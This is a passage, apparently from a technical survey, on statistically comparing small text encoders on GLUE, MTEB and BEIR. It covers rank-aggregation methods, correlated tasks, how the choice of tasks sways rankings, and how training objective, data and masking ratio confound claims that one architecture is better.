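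EdgeCoder's average lead over MiniLM is almost three times its standard error from sampling, but the Wilcoxon test gives it a p-value of 0.82. The standard error describes how much the lead would change with new examples of the same eight tasks. The Wilcoxon test treats the tasks as a sample and checks whether one model tends to do better across tasks of this kind. EdgeCoder probably has the higher average on these eight tasks, but the results give no reason to expect it to beat MiniLM on a ninth.

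Counting wins can magnify small errors in the table. As explained earlier, EdgeCoder's MRPC score is the mean of accuracy and F1, while Ettin's is probably plain accuracy. If MiniLM's copied score is also accuracy, the comparable score for EdgeCoder is about 90.5 instead of 91.8. Using that score lowers EdgeCoder's lead in the average only from 1.4 to 1.2 points, but MiniLM then wins five tasks to three.

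For three or more models, Demšar recommends the Friedman test. It ranks the models on each task and checks whether their mean ranks $R_j$ differ more than chance would produce. With $k$ models and $N$ tasks, the statistic is

$$\chi^2_F = \frac{12N}{k(k+1)}\left[\sum_j R_j^2 - \frac{k(k+1)^2}{4}\right]$$

Based on the printed scores, EdgeCoder has a mean rank of 1.63, MiniLM 1.69 and Ettin 2.69. The test statistic is 5.7, just below the 6.0 required for significance at the 5% level. Eight tasks are too few to establish that these three encoders differ in rank, even though Ettin is last or tied for last on most of them.

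### Why related tasks count for less

All of these tests assume that the tasks are independent, but in encoder benchmarks they are not. MNLI and RTE are both entailment tasks. In many recent papers, training on RTE, MRPC and STS-B starts from the network fine-tuned on MNLI, so a lucky MNLI run can raise scores on four tasks, and an unusually good pretraining seed can raise them on all eight.

Suppose that the eight tasks form four pairs and that the same model always wins both tasks in a pair. A clean sweep then provides the evidence of four coin tosses, and the p-value is 0.125 instead of 0.008. More generally, if the differences on $T$ tasks have the same variance $\sigma^2$ and an average correlation of $\rho$, the variance of their mean is

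$$\frac{\sigma^2}{T}\left[1 + (T-1)\rho\right]$$

With eight tasks and a correlation of 0.3, the variance is 3.1 times what it would be if the tasks were independent, so the eight tasks provide only about as much information as 2.6 independent ones. The p-values in the table above are probably too small, particularly for the 27 Turkish datasets, ten of which test some form of retrieval.

One way to test a ranking is to remove some of the related datasets and see whether the ranking changes. *On the Robustness of Multilingual Text Embedding Rankings Across Learning Tasks* (2026) does this for multilingual models that turn texts into vectors. It ranks the models by several methods and tests how much each ranking changes with the selection of datasets, taking correlations between datasets into account.

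Another problem, besides correlation, is that GLUE's tasks aren't a random sample of all language tasks, so even a valid p-value would apply only to a hypothetical population of similar tasks.

### Counting the tasks with a real difference

A different approach is to test each task separately and then estimate how many of the differences are real. Testing eight tasks at the 5% level would produce at least one false alarm about a third of the time if the models were equally good and the tasks independent. Dror and colleagues proposed a method in 2017 that corrects for this. Its simplest version sorts the $N$ p-values from smallest to largest and multiplies the $u$-th by $N - u + 1$. The estimated number of real differences is the largest $u$ for which this product and all earlier ones are at most 0.05. The chance of overestimating this number is at most 5%, even if the tasks are correlated.

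For EdgeCoder and Ettin, the agreement regression gives rough p-values of 0.001 on MNLI, 0.002 on RTE and 0.005 on CoLA. Multiplying these by 8, 7 and 6 respectively gives 0.008, 0.014 and 0.03. No other task has a p-value near the 0.01 needed for a fourth, so the estimate is three tasks. The evidence is strongest for MNLI, which contributes only 6% of the lead in the average.

These p-values account only for sampling error, not for the fact that both models' scores are the best of a sweep on the same examples. The count also doesn't show how large the differences are, and on a test set as large as QQP's even a trivial difference can be statistically significant. But "better on at least three of eight tasks" is more informative than "2.5 points better on average", and one or two small tasks are much less likely to produce it alone.

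### Rankings of many models

A leaderboard has to put dozens of models in order, and several methods do this without averaging scores. Peyrard and colleagues argued in 2021 for the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians also use to rate chess players. It gives each model $i$ a strength $\theta_i$ and assumes that the probability of $i$ beating $j$ is

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{e^{\theta_i}}{e^{\theta_i} + e^{\theta_j}}$$

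The encoders' estimated strengths are the values that make the observed wins most likely. Two encoders can be compared on a whole task or, with more data, on a single example. *ONEBench to Test Them All* (2024) uses the Plackett-Luce model, which extends this method from pairs to whole rankings.

On each task, the Borda count gives a model one point for every model it beats. Ranking models by their total points produces the same order as ranking them by mean rank. *MMTEB* (2025), a large benchmark for text embeddings, reports mean scores but ranks models by Borda count. In 2022, Colombo and colleagues proposed using Kemeny consensus, which finds the ranking that disagrees with the individual task rankings on the fewest pairs of models. Finding it can take too long when there are many models, so the Borda count is often used as an approximation.

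These methods rank the three small encoders slightly differently. EdgeCoder and MiniLM each win four tasks against the other, so Kemeny consensus leaves them tied and puts Ettin last. The Borda count puts EdgeCoder narrowly first because EdgeCoder beats Ettin more often than MiniLM does. For the same reason, Bradley-Terry gives EdgeCoder a 52% chance of beating MiniLM. With the corrected MRPC score, all three methods put MiniLM first, but EdgeCoder still has the highest mean by more than a point.

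Ettin's presence in the table therefore breaks a tie between two other models. This is an example of a general limitation. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, treat tasks as voters and models as candidates, and apply a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow proved about elections. Suppose a method uses only each task's ranking and must produce an overall order for any combination of rankings of three or more models. It can't meet all of these conditions:

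- If every task ranks A above B, the overall ranking does too.
- The order of A and B doesn't depend on how other models do.
- No single task decides every comparison.

Borda counts and win rates fail the second condition. Majority voting between each pair of models meets it, but can produce a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) looked for both problems in the results of 23 language models on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. They treated measures such as accuracy and response time as the voters. They found at least one cycle in 51 subjects, and in 44 they could reverse the order of two models by adding another model. Because they searched for these cases, the counts show that such problems are possible in most subjects, not that they affect most comparisons.

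They also found conditions under which majority voting always gives a consistent order. One is that the models can be lined up so that, on each measure, models rank lower the further they are from the top-ranked model in either direction. For encoders, the line might run from small and fast to large and accurate. This condition held for all 57 subjects in 1,426 of 3,486 combinations of models and measures.

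The choice of method often makes little difference at the top of a table. *Vote'n'Rank* (2022) applied seven alternatives to the mean to 30 models on the GLUE leaderboard. All seven ranked the same model first. Four replaced one of the mean's top three models, and five replaced one of its top seven. The method matters most when models score close together, and most of the claims in papers are about such models.

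Even simple averages can rank models differently, depending on whether they weight tasks or categories equally. MTEB, a collection of tests for text embeddings, has 41 English tasks in seven categories. Among the four small encoders that Shtopko and colleagues compare, MiniLM ranks first with 51.3 when categories are weighted equally, but last with 53.9 when tasks are. Ettin goes from last to tied for first. The four models' scores span only 0.4 points by one average and 0.3 by the other, so neither ranking is very reliable.

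### Choosing the tasks

The choice of tasks can matter more than the method for combining their scores. Of the 70 ways to choose four of GLUE's eight tasks, 55 include CoLA or RTE, and EdgeCoder has a higher mean than MiniLM in all of them. MiniLM has the higher mean in 13 of the 15 that include neither.

Dehghani and colleagues ranked 55 models on each of the 70 possible selections of four tasks from SuperGLUE's eight. Six different models came first in at least one selection, and there were almost 60 different top-three lists. The eight individual tasks had six different winners. The average Kendall correlation between a task's ranking and the overall ranking was 0.65, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

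Noise probably explains part of this. Many of the 55 models were variants of the same architecture, and scores on some SuperGLUE tasks, such as COPA, can vary widely between runs, so chance alone would produce different winners on different tasks. The benchmark still separated good models from bad ones. In a closer comparison of ten designs, three weak ones did not reach the top five in any of the selections that Dehghani and colleagues list.

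The choice of tasks can also favour one type of model. Six of the eight usual GLUE tasks involve pairs of texts. Dehghani and colleagues point out that this suits networks that process both texts together, which is often too slow for real systems that compare many texts. They argue that other equally plausible tasks might have encouraged researchers to develop different architectures.

### Diverse tasks and stable rankings

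Zhang and Hardt found that benchmarks with more diverse tasks rank models less stably. They measured diversity by how much the tasks disagree about the order of the models, from 0 for identical rankings to 1 for random ones. To measure stability, they simulated replacing some of each task's labels with random ones. On average, this shrinks all differences between models on a task by the same factor and leaves the task's ranking unchanged, so it is equivalent to giving the task less weight. They then used an algorithm to search for the weights that reordered the models most.

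On GLUE, with 87 models, diversity was 0.16. The search could reverse 11% of all pairs of models and move one model by 72% of the table's length. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, whose six tasks range from common sense to mathematics, diversity was 0.82 and the search could reverse 54% of pairs. Across benchmarks, diversity and the share of reversible pairs correlated at 0.96.

Some of this relationship follows from the definitions, because no choice of weights can change the result if all tasks rank the models in the same order. The search was also extreme, since it could replace up to 99% of a task's labels. But even when every task kept at least 10% of its labels, the largest move on the real benchmarks was between 18% and 71% of the table.

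The average score is stable when tasks agree on which encoders are better, but each task then adds little information. Tasks that disagree add more, though they also make the average depend on how much weight each one gets. Weighting tasks equally is still a choice, no matter how many tasks are included.

### Whether to use a single number

The plain mean has several advantages. Anyone can recompute it from the table, and adding a third model doesn't change the difference between the first two. It keeps the size of each difference, whereas a rank-based method treats an 8-point difference on RTE the same as a 0.1-point difference on QQP. The difference between two models' means is also the mean of their differences on each task, so a reader can see that CoLA and RTE produced most of EdgeCoder's lead.

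A mean also limits selective reporting if the team decides how to calculate it in advance. With 27 datasets, almost any encoder leads on a few, and a paper without an overall score could emphasise those. The TabiBERT team chose its weights before looking at any test scores and reported the categories where its model trails.

The argument against a single number is that few people need an all-round encoder. Dehghani and colleagues note that averaging favours all-round models over one that excels at a single task, which may be the only task a user has. For example, the averages for TabiBERT (77.28) and BERTurk (75.66) don't show which uses each model suits. *TabiBERT* calls BERTurk a strong choice for classifying, tagging and comparing short texts, and recommends its own model for longer inputs.

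An average does little harm if the paper also reports the difference on each task, with its uncertainty, and how much of the lead remains when the task with the largest difference is left out. TabiBERT's lead, for example, falls from 1.6 points to 0.5 without question answering. Users who know which tasks they need can also set their own weights. A company that only sorts short messages could put all the weight on text classification, where TabiBERT and BERTurk are 0.02 points apart.

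## Whether the gain comes from the architecture, the data or the training objective

Encoders from different teams rarely differ in architecture alone. They usually also differ in the pretraining objective, the pretraining text, the number of tokens seen, the tokenizer, the size and the maximum input length. When a new encoder really does score higher than an older one on a set of tasks, any of these differences could have produced the gain, though the developers often credit the encoder's design.

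### From BERT to RoBERTa

RoBERTa showed in 2019 how much an encoder can gain without a new architecture. At base size, it compares with BERT as follows:

| | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 12, with 768 numbers per token | Same |
| Objective | MLM, plus judging whether one passage follows another | MLM only |
| Text | Wikipedia and books | The same, plus news, stories and web pages |
| Tokenizer | Ignores spaces | Encodes spaces, larger vocabulary |
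| Parameters | 110 million | 125 million |
| Maximum input | 512 tokens | 512 tokens |

RoBERTa's developers also improved the optimisation. RoBERTa averages 86.4 on GLUE against BERT's 84.7 at base size, and 88.9 against 85.2 at large size. The two models have the same layers, and RoBERTa's extra parameters come from its larger vocabulary, so nearly all of the gain must come from how RoBERTa was trained. If an encoder with a new architecture beats BERT by two points, better training could therefore explain the whole difference.

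Aßenmacher and Heumann (2020), in *On the comparability of Pre-trained Language Models*, examined this problem across the encoders and decoders of the time. They attributed progress to better architectures, larger text collections and more computing power, and concluded that nobody could completely separate the effects of the three. To try to separate these effects, the developers of XLNet, a 2019 rival to BERT, trained six BERT-base-sized versions on the same text as BERT, and RoBERTa's developers varied the model size and the text. But Aßenmacher and Heumann found no clear guidelines on which comparisons a new model needs.

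Other teams often couldn't repeat a model's training. The book collection used for BERT was no longer available for download, and its reported size ranged from 800 to 985 million words. XLNet's developers had filtered web text for quality without explaining how.

It is also hard to tell where ModernBERT's gain comes from, because its developers have not released its training data. Ettin uses public data, but Weller and colleagues list four other changes to ModernBERT's recipe. For example, they hid 15% of tokens instead of 30% in the last phase of training, and they didn't average the weights of several checkpoints, which they expect would have raised scores. Ettin's half-point lead over ModernBERT therefore doesn't measure how good the public data is.

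### Three French encoders trained on one corpus

Antoun, Sagot and Seddah (2025), in *ModernBERT or DeBERTaV3?*, compared French encoders pretrained on the same text with the same tokenizer. Two of the encoders already existed, one modelled on RoBERTa and one on DeBERTaV3, and the researchers pretrained a base-size ModernBERT themselves. The corpus contained 275 billion tokens, mostly web text with some academic writing and Wikipedia. The researchers tuned the settings for every model and task, and averaged the results over five fine-tuning seeds.

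The table shows their results, with the spread over seeds. The last model is a second ModernBERT trained on different text from the first. The last column is the DeBERTaV3-type model's lead over the first ModernBERT, divided by the standard error of that lead, treating the spreads as standard deviations.

| Task | RoBERTa type | DeBERTaV3 type | ModernBERT | ModernBERT, filtered text | Lead in standard errors |
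|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named entities (F1) | 91.99 ± 0.96 | 93.40 ± 0.62 | 92.03 ± 0.14 | 91.80 ± 0.47 | 4.8 |
| Question answering (F1) | 80.39 ± 0.36 | 83.04 ± 0.19 | 81.34 ± 0.35 | 81.11 ± 0.26 | 9.5 |
| Question answering (exact match) | 61.35 ± 0.39 | 64.29 ± 0.31 | 61.47 ± 0.46 | 62.07 ± 0.44 | 11.4 |
| Amazon reviews (accuracy) | 95.07 ± 0.11 | 95.63 ± 0.16 | 95.18 ± 0.20 | 95.04 ± 0.09 | 3.9 |
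| Paraphrases (accuracy) | 92.00 ± 0.24 | 93.06 ± 0.45 | 92.79 ± 0.22 | 92.55 ± 0.54 | 1.2 |
| Entailment (accuracy) | 81.75 ± 0.62 | 84.82 ± 0.54 | 83.28 ± 0.34 | 83.66 ± 0.67 | 5.4 |

The DeBERTaV3-type model scores highest on all five tasks, and only its lead on paraphrases could easily be due to variation between fine-tuning seeds. This reverses the order of the GLUE averages that ModernBERT's developers reported for English, but it agrees with the best-supported difference in their table, DeBERTaV3's lead on MNLI.

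ModernBERT scores higher than the RoBERTa-type model on every task. Antoun and colleagues call this lead consistent, but it is clear only for paraphrases, entailment and question-answering F1. On named entity recognition, the gap is 0.04 points. Both models were trained with masked language modelling, so comparing them comes closest to testing architecture alone.

The study has one pretraining run per model, so the spreads don't show how much a new pretraining seed would change the scores. If scores vary between pretraining runs with a standard deviation of 0.4 points, as in the earlier example, the difference between two single checkpoints has a standard deviation of 0.57 points. The leads of 1.4 to 1.7 points on named entities, question answering (F1) and entailment would still be hard to explain by chance, but chance could easily produce the 0.45-point lead on reviews.

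ModernBERT also had more training. It trained on a trillion tokens, more than three passes through the corpus, while the DeBERTaV3-type model made one pass. Extra passes normally help or do nothing, so this imbalance makes the result for the DeBERTaV3 design more convincing.

ModernBERT, however, trained faster. It took about 1,300 GPU-hours, against about 2,700 for the DeBERTaV3-type model, and it processed more text, so it used roughly a seventh of the GPU time per token. Much of this speed comes from software optimisations that DeBERTa's code lacked, rather than from the design itself. DeBERTaV3's design performed better for a given amount of text, which matters most for languages with little text. The study doesn't show which design would perform better for a given amount of computing time.

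The conclusion is further limited because some of the researchers had also developed the two older French encoders, whereas they took most of ModernBERT's pretraining settings from the English version without retuning them. Several ModernBERT runs failed on question answering, while none did with the older designs, so a user who can do only a few fine-tuning runs might see a larger gap than the table shows.

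### Separating architecture from objective

The DeBERTaV3-type model differs from ModernBERT in two ways at once. Its attention mechanism handles the content and position of tokens separately, and it trains with RTD instead of MLM. Let $y_{D,\text{RTD}}$ be the score of the DeBERTa architecture trained with RTD, and $y_{M,\text{MLM}}$ that of the ModernBERT architecture trained with MLM. The lead is then

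$$y_{D,\text{RTD}} - y_{M,\text{MLM}} = \underbrace{(y_{D,\text{RTD}} - y_{D,\text{MLM}})}_{\text{objective}} + \underbrace{(y_{D,\text{MLM}} - y_{M,\text{MLM}})}_{\text{architecture}}$$

Both terms contain $y_{D,\text{MLM}}$, the score of a DeBERTa encoder trained with MLM on the French corpus, but the study doesn't include that model. If RTD raised DeBERTa's score on French entailment by 2.5 points, as it did on MNLI in English, the objective would account for more than DeBERTa's whole 1.5-point lead, and ModernBERT's architecture would be one point better.

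A fourth model, ModernBERT trained with RTD, would complete the design and show whether RTD helps both architectures equally. If it doesn't, how much of the gain comes from the objective depends on the architecture.

The French results don't show why ModernBERT had the higher average in English. Its training text, its tuning and chance all remain possible explanations. Testing the effect of the training text would require training DeBERTaV3 on ModernBERT's data, which hasn't been released.

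### Better training text

Antoun and colleagues trained their second ModernBERT on a trillion tokens of French text, filtered for quality and with duplicates removed. It reached its final level sooner than the first ModernBERT but ended up with similar scores. None of the differences reaches the 2.3 standard errors needed for significance with five seeds. The new corpus is also both cleaner and more than three times as large, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of either change.

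The paper describes the model trained on filtered text as slightly better on question answering, reviews and entailment, but its table only partly supports this. In the table, that model scores lower on reviews (95.04 against 95.18), and on question answering it has a higher exact match but a lower F1. The description does fit a second table, which gives the scores after both models had trained further on longer inputs.

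That later phase has another discrepancy. The text reports a gain of 0.88 points on reviews for the model with filtered text, but the tables show a drop from 95.04 to 94.92. The 95.04 may be a misprint for 94.04, which would make the gain exactly 0.88. If so, the model with filtered text initially scored 1.1 points lower than the one with the original corpus.

Antoun and colleagues suggest that the benchmarks may be saturated, or that this kind of encoder gains little from more data. Saturation is plausible for the reviews, where all four models score within 0.6 points of one another. It is a poor explanation for question answering and entailment, where the DeBERTaV3-type model scores 1.9 and 1.2 points higher than the ModernBERT trained on filtered text, so better text could still have raised ModernBERT's scores.

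### Matched encoders and decoders

Training a family of models with one recipe lets researchers repeat a comparison at several sizes. Weller and colleagues trained an encoder and a decoder at each of six sizes, from 17 million to 1 billion parameters, on the same data with the same layers and settings. The encoders use MLM, and the decoders use causal language modelling, which predicts each token from the ones before it.

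| Parameters | Encoder on MNLI | Decoder on MNLI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 million | 79.5 | 77.6 | 1.9 |
| 32 million | 83.4 | 80.4 | 3.0 |
| 68 million | 87.0 | 83.9 | 3.1 |
| 150 million | 89.2 | 85.6 | 3.6 |
| 400 million | 91.3 | 88.2 | 3.1 |
| 1 billion | 91.8 | 89.9 | 1.9 |

The encoder beats the decoder of the same size every time, and usually the next larger one too. Each row comes from a separate pair of pretraining runs, so one unusually good checkpoint can't explain the pattern. On text-generation benchmarks, the decoders have the higher average at all six sizes. The design can't separate the effect of the training objective from that of attention direction, because the two always change together.

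Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026), in *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?*, compared the same two objectives in more detail. They trained 38 models with 210 million to 1 billion parameters, showing all of them the same text in the same order. During fine-tuning, every model could look in both directions, including those pretrained causally. They repeated the fine-tuning with five seeds and reported 95% confidence intervals. These are the results for 610 million parameters, with 40% of tokens hidden in MLM:

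| Task | MLM | Causal | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 91.4 | 91.1 | 0.3 |
| QQP | 87.0 | 84.1 | 2.8 |
| MNLI | 82.6 | 75.5 | 7.1 |
| CoNLL-2003 | 91.6 | 92.2 | −0.6 |
| SQuAD 1.1 | 77.8 | 69.4 | 8.3 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 70.6 | 56.4 | 14.2 |

The effect of the objective ranges from almost nothing on SST-2 to 14 points on SQuAD 2.0. On a benchmark of only sentiment and named-entity tasks, the objective would seem hardly to matter. The scores are low partly because fine-tuning stopped after at most 1,000 updates, which cover about a twelfth of MNLI's training set. This limit also favours models that adapt quickly.

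The result of a controlled study can also depend on how one of the compared models was trained. The causal model averages 92.7 over three named-entity datasets and the MLM model averages 92.2, a difference that Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues describe as a substantial lead. But the lead disappears when the MLM model is trained with 20% of tokens hidden, because that version scores 92.8.

Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues' confidence intervals cover variation across fine-tuning seeds, but not pretraining seeds. On SQuAD 2.0, their two larger models score five to nine points lower when trained with 30% of tokens masked than with 20% or 40%. They describe a U-shaped effect of the masking ratio, but two poor pretraining runs would produce the same curve. A second pretraining run at 30% would help distinguish these explanations.

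### How the amount of training changes the answer

The two studies differ on whether a good encoder can start out as a decoder. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues found that causal training followed by MLM gives better results than MLM alone for the same number of steps. Weller and colleagues trained their finished decoders on another 50 billion tokens with a masked objective, but the converted models still scored well below the encoders. At 400 million parameters, the converted decoder scored 87.6 on MNLI, compared with 91.3 for the encoder.

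Weller and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the amount of training. Causal models learn from every token, while models trained with MLM learn only from the hidden ones, so causal models improve faster at first. The other study stopped at about 100 billion tokens, compared with around 2 trillion for most Ettin models. That study's intermediate results support this explanation. The causal model led on MNLI by 66.8 to 56.9 after about 12 billion tokens, but trailed by 73.9 to 79.4 by 47 billion.

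The studies also tested different things, since the masked phase took up a large share of a short training run in one and was a brief addition to a very long run in the other. A team with little computing power could reasonably follow the first result even if the second holds for fully trained models.

Research on how many tokens to hide shows the same dependence. Earlier studies, using 10 to 100 billion tokens, found that larger models benefit from more masking. Park and colleagues trained until scores levelled off and found the opposite for classification. Their GLUE averages were higher with 15% of tokens hidden than with 50% at all three model sizes, by 1.4, 0.6 and 1.1 points. They let models with less masking train on more tokens because those models learn more slowly, so their result shows which masking ratio is best when computing power is plentiful.

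These experiments also help explain UltraBERT's lead. A plain 150-million-parameter encoder from the same series scored 88.3 on GLUE with 30% of tokens hidden, almost the same as ModernBERT, which also hides 30%. With 6% hidden and more training, it scored 89.5. The finished UltraBERT of that size scored the same, even though Park and colleagues had added separate output layers for two masking ratios and trained it to imitate a larger model. At base size, lighter masking with longer training is therefore enough to explain UltraBERT's lead on GLUE. The additional steps mainly improved its search results.

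### Why replaced-token detection helps on CoLA

Sometimes a pretraining objective closely resembles a benchmark task. CoLA asks whether a sentence is acceptable English, and RTD trains an encoder to notice words that don't belong in their context. To measure the effect of this similarity, Park and colleagues took a 150-million-parameter encoder trained with MLM and continued its training with RTD for 100 billion tokens. Its CoLA score rose from 61.6 to 71.5, while its average on the other seven GLUE tasks rose only from 91.2 to 91.7.

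The gain on CoLA corresponds to about 4 points of accuracy, or 43 of the 1,043 development sentences. This gain alone would raise the eight-task average by 1.2 points, four times ModernBERT's reported lead over DeBERTaV3. The gain on the other tasks is only slightly larger than its sampling standard error of about 0.4 points.

The experiment lacks a control that received another 100 billion tokens of MLM. The original model had already trained until its scores levelled off, so continuing with the same masking would probably have changed little. But that model had trained with half of its tokens hidden, and switching to less heavily corrupted text could have helped regardless of the objective. An MLM control with lighter masking would show how much of the 9.9 points is specific to RTD.

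Other results are consistent with this. Park and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Di Liello and colleagues, in which ELECTRA clearly beat models trained with other objectives only on CoLA, RTE and STS-B. On CoLA, DeBERTaV3 leads ModernBERT by 4.1 points, and EdgeCoder, also trained with RTD, leads the Ettin model of similar size by 7.5 points.

RTD may have broader advantages too. Park and colleagues compared it with MLM on SQuAD 2.0 and the GLUE tasks other than CoLA. They adjusted the setup so that both methods altered the same share of tokens, because RTD's helper network often guesses the original word and leaves the text unchanged. RTD did better, most clearly at the usual setting of about 15% of tokens altered, and its advantage shrank when the share was much higher or lower. They attribute the advantage to RTD's use of plausible wrong words, which give the encoder some information about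 the context that blank markers don't. The French study had no acceptability task, so similarity to CoLA can't explain the DeBERTaV3-type model's lead there.

### Whether to leave CoLA out

Park and colleagues exclude CoLA when they compare RTD with MLM, arguing that CoLA scores reflect the form of the training objective more than the encoder's general quality. Excluding it can considerably change the gap between two models. Without CoLA, ModernBERT's lead over DeBERTaV3 at base size grows from 0.3 points or less to about 0.8, and EdgeCoder's lead over Ettin shrinks from 2.4 points to 1.7.

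An encoder that does better on CoLA is better at recognising unacceptable sentences, even if its training objective resembles the task, and that matters to someone building a grammar checker. Similarity between objective and task is also a matter of degree. Training with context from both sides prepares a model for finding answers in a passage, but nobody would drop SQuAD from a comparison of masked and causal language modelling for that reason. If researchers could exclude any task that suits a competitor's objective, they could produce almost any ranking.

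Whether to exclude CoLA therefore depends on the claim. An average without CoLA is more informative if the claim is that RTD produces better encoders in general, because one task that closely resembles RTD shouldn't supply most of the evidence. If the claim is about GLUE, CoLA belongs in the average because it is part of the benchmark. Reporting both averages takes one extra column and removes the temptation to choose between them after seeing the scores.

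### Instruction data in pretraining

Pretraining text can also resemble the benchmark. The mixtures for Ettin and UltraBERT both include FLAN, a collection of labelled datasets rewritten as instructions with answers. FLAN makes up 1.0% of Ettin's first two training phases and 5.4% of the last, and 2.2% of UltraBERT's mixture (44 billion tokens).

If the FLAN portion contains GLUE's training sets, these encoders were trained on labelled GLUE examples before fine-tuning began. UltraBERT's training made 2.3 passes over its FLAN data, about as many as fine-tuning makes over MNLI. The scores would still be valid, since GLUE's training sets are there to be trained on, but a comparison with RoBERTa would no longer isolate the effect of the architecture or the objective. The advantage from this earlier training would probably be largest on tasks such as RTE, which have few fine-tuning examples. Development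 examples in the mixture would be more serious, because they would inflate the scores themselves.

Both papers list FLAN as a single entry without naming its datasets. The two teams have released their pretraining data, so other researchers can search it for GLUE sentences. Weller and colleagues also published the order of their data during training, which would show when each example appeared.

The FLAN instruction data did affect UltraBERT. Park and colleagues report that the model can follow simple instructions and answer multiple-choice questions without fine-tuning. They also found that changing the proportions of the datasets during training, on several different schedules, barely affected scores after fine-tuning. This is mild evidence that FLAN has little influence on the GLUE results, but removing FLAN altogether would be a stronger test.

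Neither paper reports such a test. Researchers could feasibly train one pair of encoders with FLAN and another without it, since the smallest Ettin model took about six days to train on four H100 chips. They could then compare the two pairs on tasks inside and outside the collection. If FLAN helped only on tasks it contains, part of the recent progress on GLUE would come from earlier exposure to the tasks. A similar gain on other tasks would suggest that instruction data makes encoders better in general.

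## Whether the ranking holds for other tasks, languages and uses

Warner and colleagues compare six base-size encoders. DeBERTaV3-base ranks second on GLUE, with 88.1, but last in their main test of document search, with 20.2. BERT scores lower on GLUE, with 84.7, but nearly twice as high in search, with 38.9.

### A strong classifier that searches badly

The search test uses encoders differently from GLUE. On GLUE's sentence-pair tasks, the encoder reads both texts at once and can compare them word by word. A search engine can't do that with millions of documents for every query. In single-vector retrieval, it instead turns each document into one vector in advance, turns the query into another, and returns the documents whose vectors are closest to the query's. Warner and colleagues fine-tuned each encoder for this task on 1.25 million examples from MS MARCO and tested it on BEIR.

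The metric, nDCG@10, rewards a system for placing relevant documents near the top of its first ten results. With $rel_i$ for the relevance of result $i$ (1 or 0 in the simplest case),

$$\text{DCG@10} = \sum_{i=1}^{10} \frac{rel_i}{\log_2(i+1)}$$

and nDCG@10 is this sum divided by its value for the best possible ordering. If a query has one relevant document, the score is 1 when that document comes first, 0.5 when it comes third, and 0 when it misses the top ten. Papers report the average multiplied by 100.

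DeBERTaV3's weakness extends to computer code. When the task is to match code to its description, it scores 17.5 and BERT 41.2. But the gap nearly closes in multi-vector retrieval, which keeps a vector for every token. A document's score is then

$$\sum_i \max_j \; q_i \cdot d_j$$

where $q_i$ and $d_j$ are the token vectors of the query and the document. Each query token finds its best match in the document, and the matches add up. Here DeBERTaV3 scores 47.1 on BEIR and BERT 49.0. Someone building a search engine could therefore see a gap of 19 points or 2, depending on the type of index.

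### The objective or the architecture

Shtopko and colleagues attribute this to replaced-token detection (RTD). RTD trains the encoder only to classify each token as original or replaced, so a token's final vector need not record which token it is or what surrounds it. MLM trains the encoder to predict hidden words, which requires it to keep this information. A classifier can do without that information because fine-tuning adapts the network to one decision, but a document vector has to summarise the text.

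Antoun and colleagues, who ran the controlled French study, instead suspected that the DeBERTa architecture lacks a way to build a document vector from its token vectors. The French encoder of the DeBERTaV3 type averages 31.2 on a French embedding benchmark, and the RoBERTa type averages 51.7. Their results can't show whether the architecture causes this gap, because the two encoders also differ in training objective.

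Other evidence suggests that the weakness comes from the RTD objective. ELECTRA, which combines RTD with BERT's ordinary architecture, also produces poor sentence vectors. In 2024, Rep and colleagues traced the problem to ELECTRA's last layer, which does worse than earlier ones. Shtopko and colleagues cite results from the Ettin paper in which DeBERTa models trained with MLM do not have this weakness.

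Their own repair adds a second task to RTD. For each token, the training program picks a window of 3 to 12 tokens with the target somewhere inside it. The encoder must then recover the target from the final vectors of the window's two end tokens. If the window starts at position $l$ and has width $w$, the vector used to predict token $i$ is, before normalisation,

$$(1-\alpha)\,h_l + \alpha\,h_{l+w-1}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{i-l}{w-1}$$

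In the window "river bank was steep", the model predicts "bank" from the vectors of "river" and "steep", weighted two thirds and one third, so both vectors must carry information about their neighbours. The second task's loss has a weight of only 0.003. Shtopko and colleagues found that a higher weight improved embeddings but lowered GLUE scores.

The resulting English encoder, EdgeCoder, scores 38.6 on the retrieval tasks of MTEB, where three encoders of similar size score 38.1 to 39.7. EdgeCoder uses DeBERTa's attention, so an encoder with this attention can produce good document vectors. It is less clear how much the window task contributed, because EdgeCoder also differs from DeBERTaV3 in size, training text and the helper network that supplies the false words. Shtopko and colleagues had no budget to train a version without the window task.

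The multi-vector result fits poorly with the explanation that RTD leaves too little information about each token in its final vector. If that were right, matching token by token should suffer as well, yet DeBERTaV3 trails BERT by only two points. One possible reason is that the multi-vector models learned from the scores of a stronger search model, which may have restored the missing information. Training a single-vector model on the same scores would test this.

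### Hiding more tokens helps search

A milder version of the conflict appears among encoders that all use MLM. Park and colleagues trained 150-million-parameter encoders with the same architecture and data mixture but hid different shares of the tokens:

| Tokens hidden | 6% | 15% | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLUE | 89.5 | 88.9 | 88.3 | 87.5 |
| BEIR | 43.5 | 43.8 | 44.2 | 45.0 |

The encoders rank in exactly opposite order on GLUE and BEIR. Each encoder had trained until its scores stopped rising. The pattern also holds at larger sizes. With 1.3 billion parameters, raising the masking rate from 15% to 50% lowers the GLUE score by 1.1 points and raises the BEIR score by 0.9.

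To look for a cause, they measured how many dimensions of the vector space each encoder really uses. If $p_k$ is the $k$-th singular value of a matrix of text vectors, divided by the sum of all of them, the effective rank is

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k\Big)$$

Effective rank equals the number of dimensions when all are equally important, and 1 when only one matters. It tended to rise with the masking ratio, which could explain the better search results, since documents have more ways to differ. Park and colleagues then raised it directly by adding a term to the training loss that pushes vectors apart. With 6% of tokens hidden, this improved BEIR scores by less than hiding 50% did, and it lowered GLUE scores. Spreading out the vectors is therefore at most part of the explanation.

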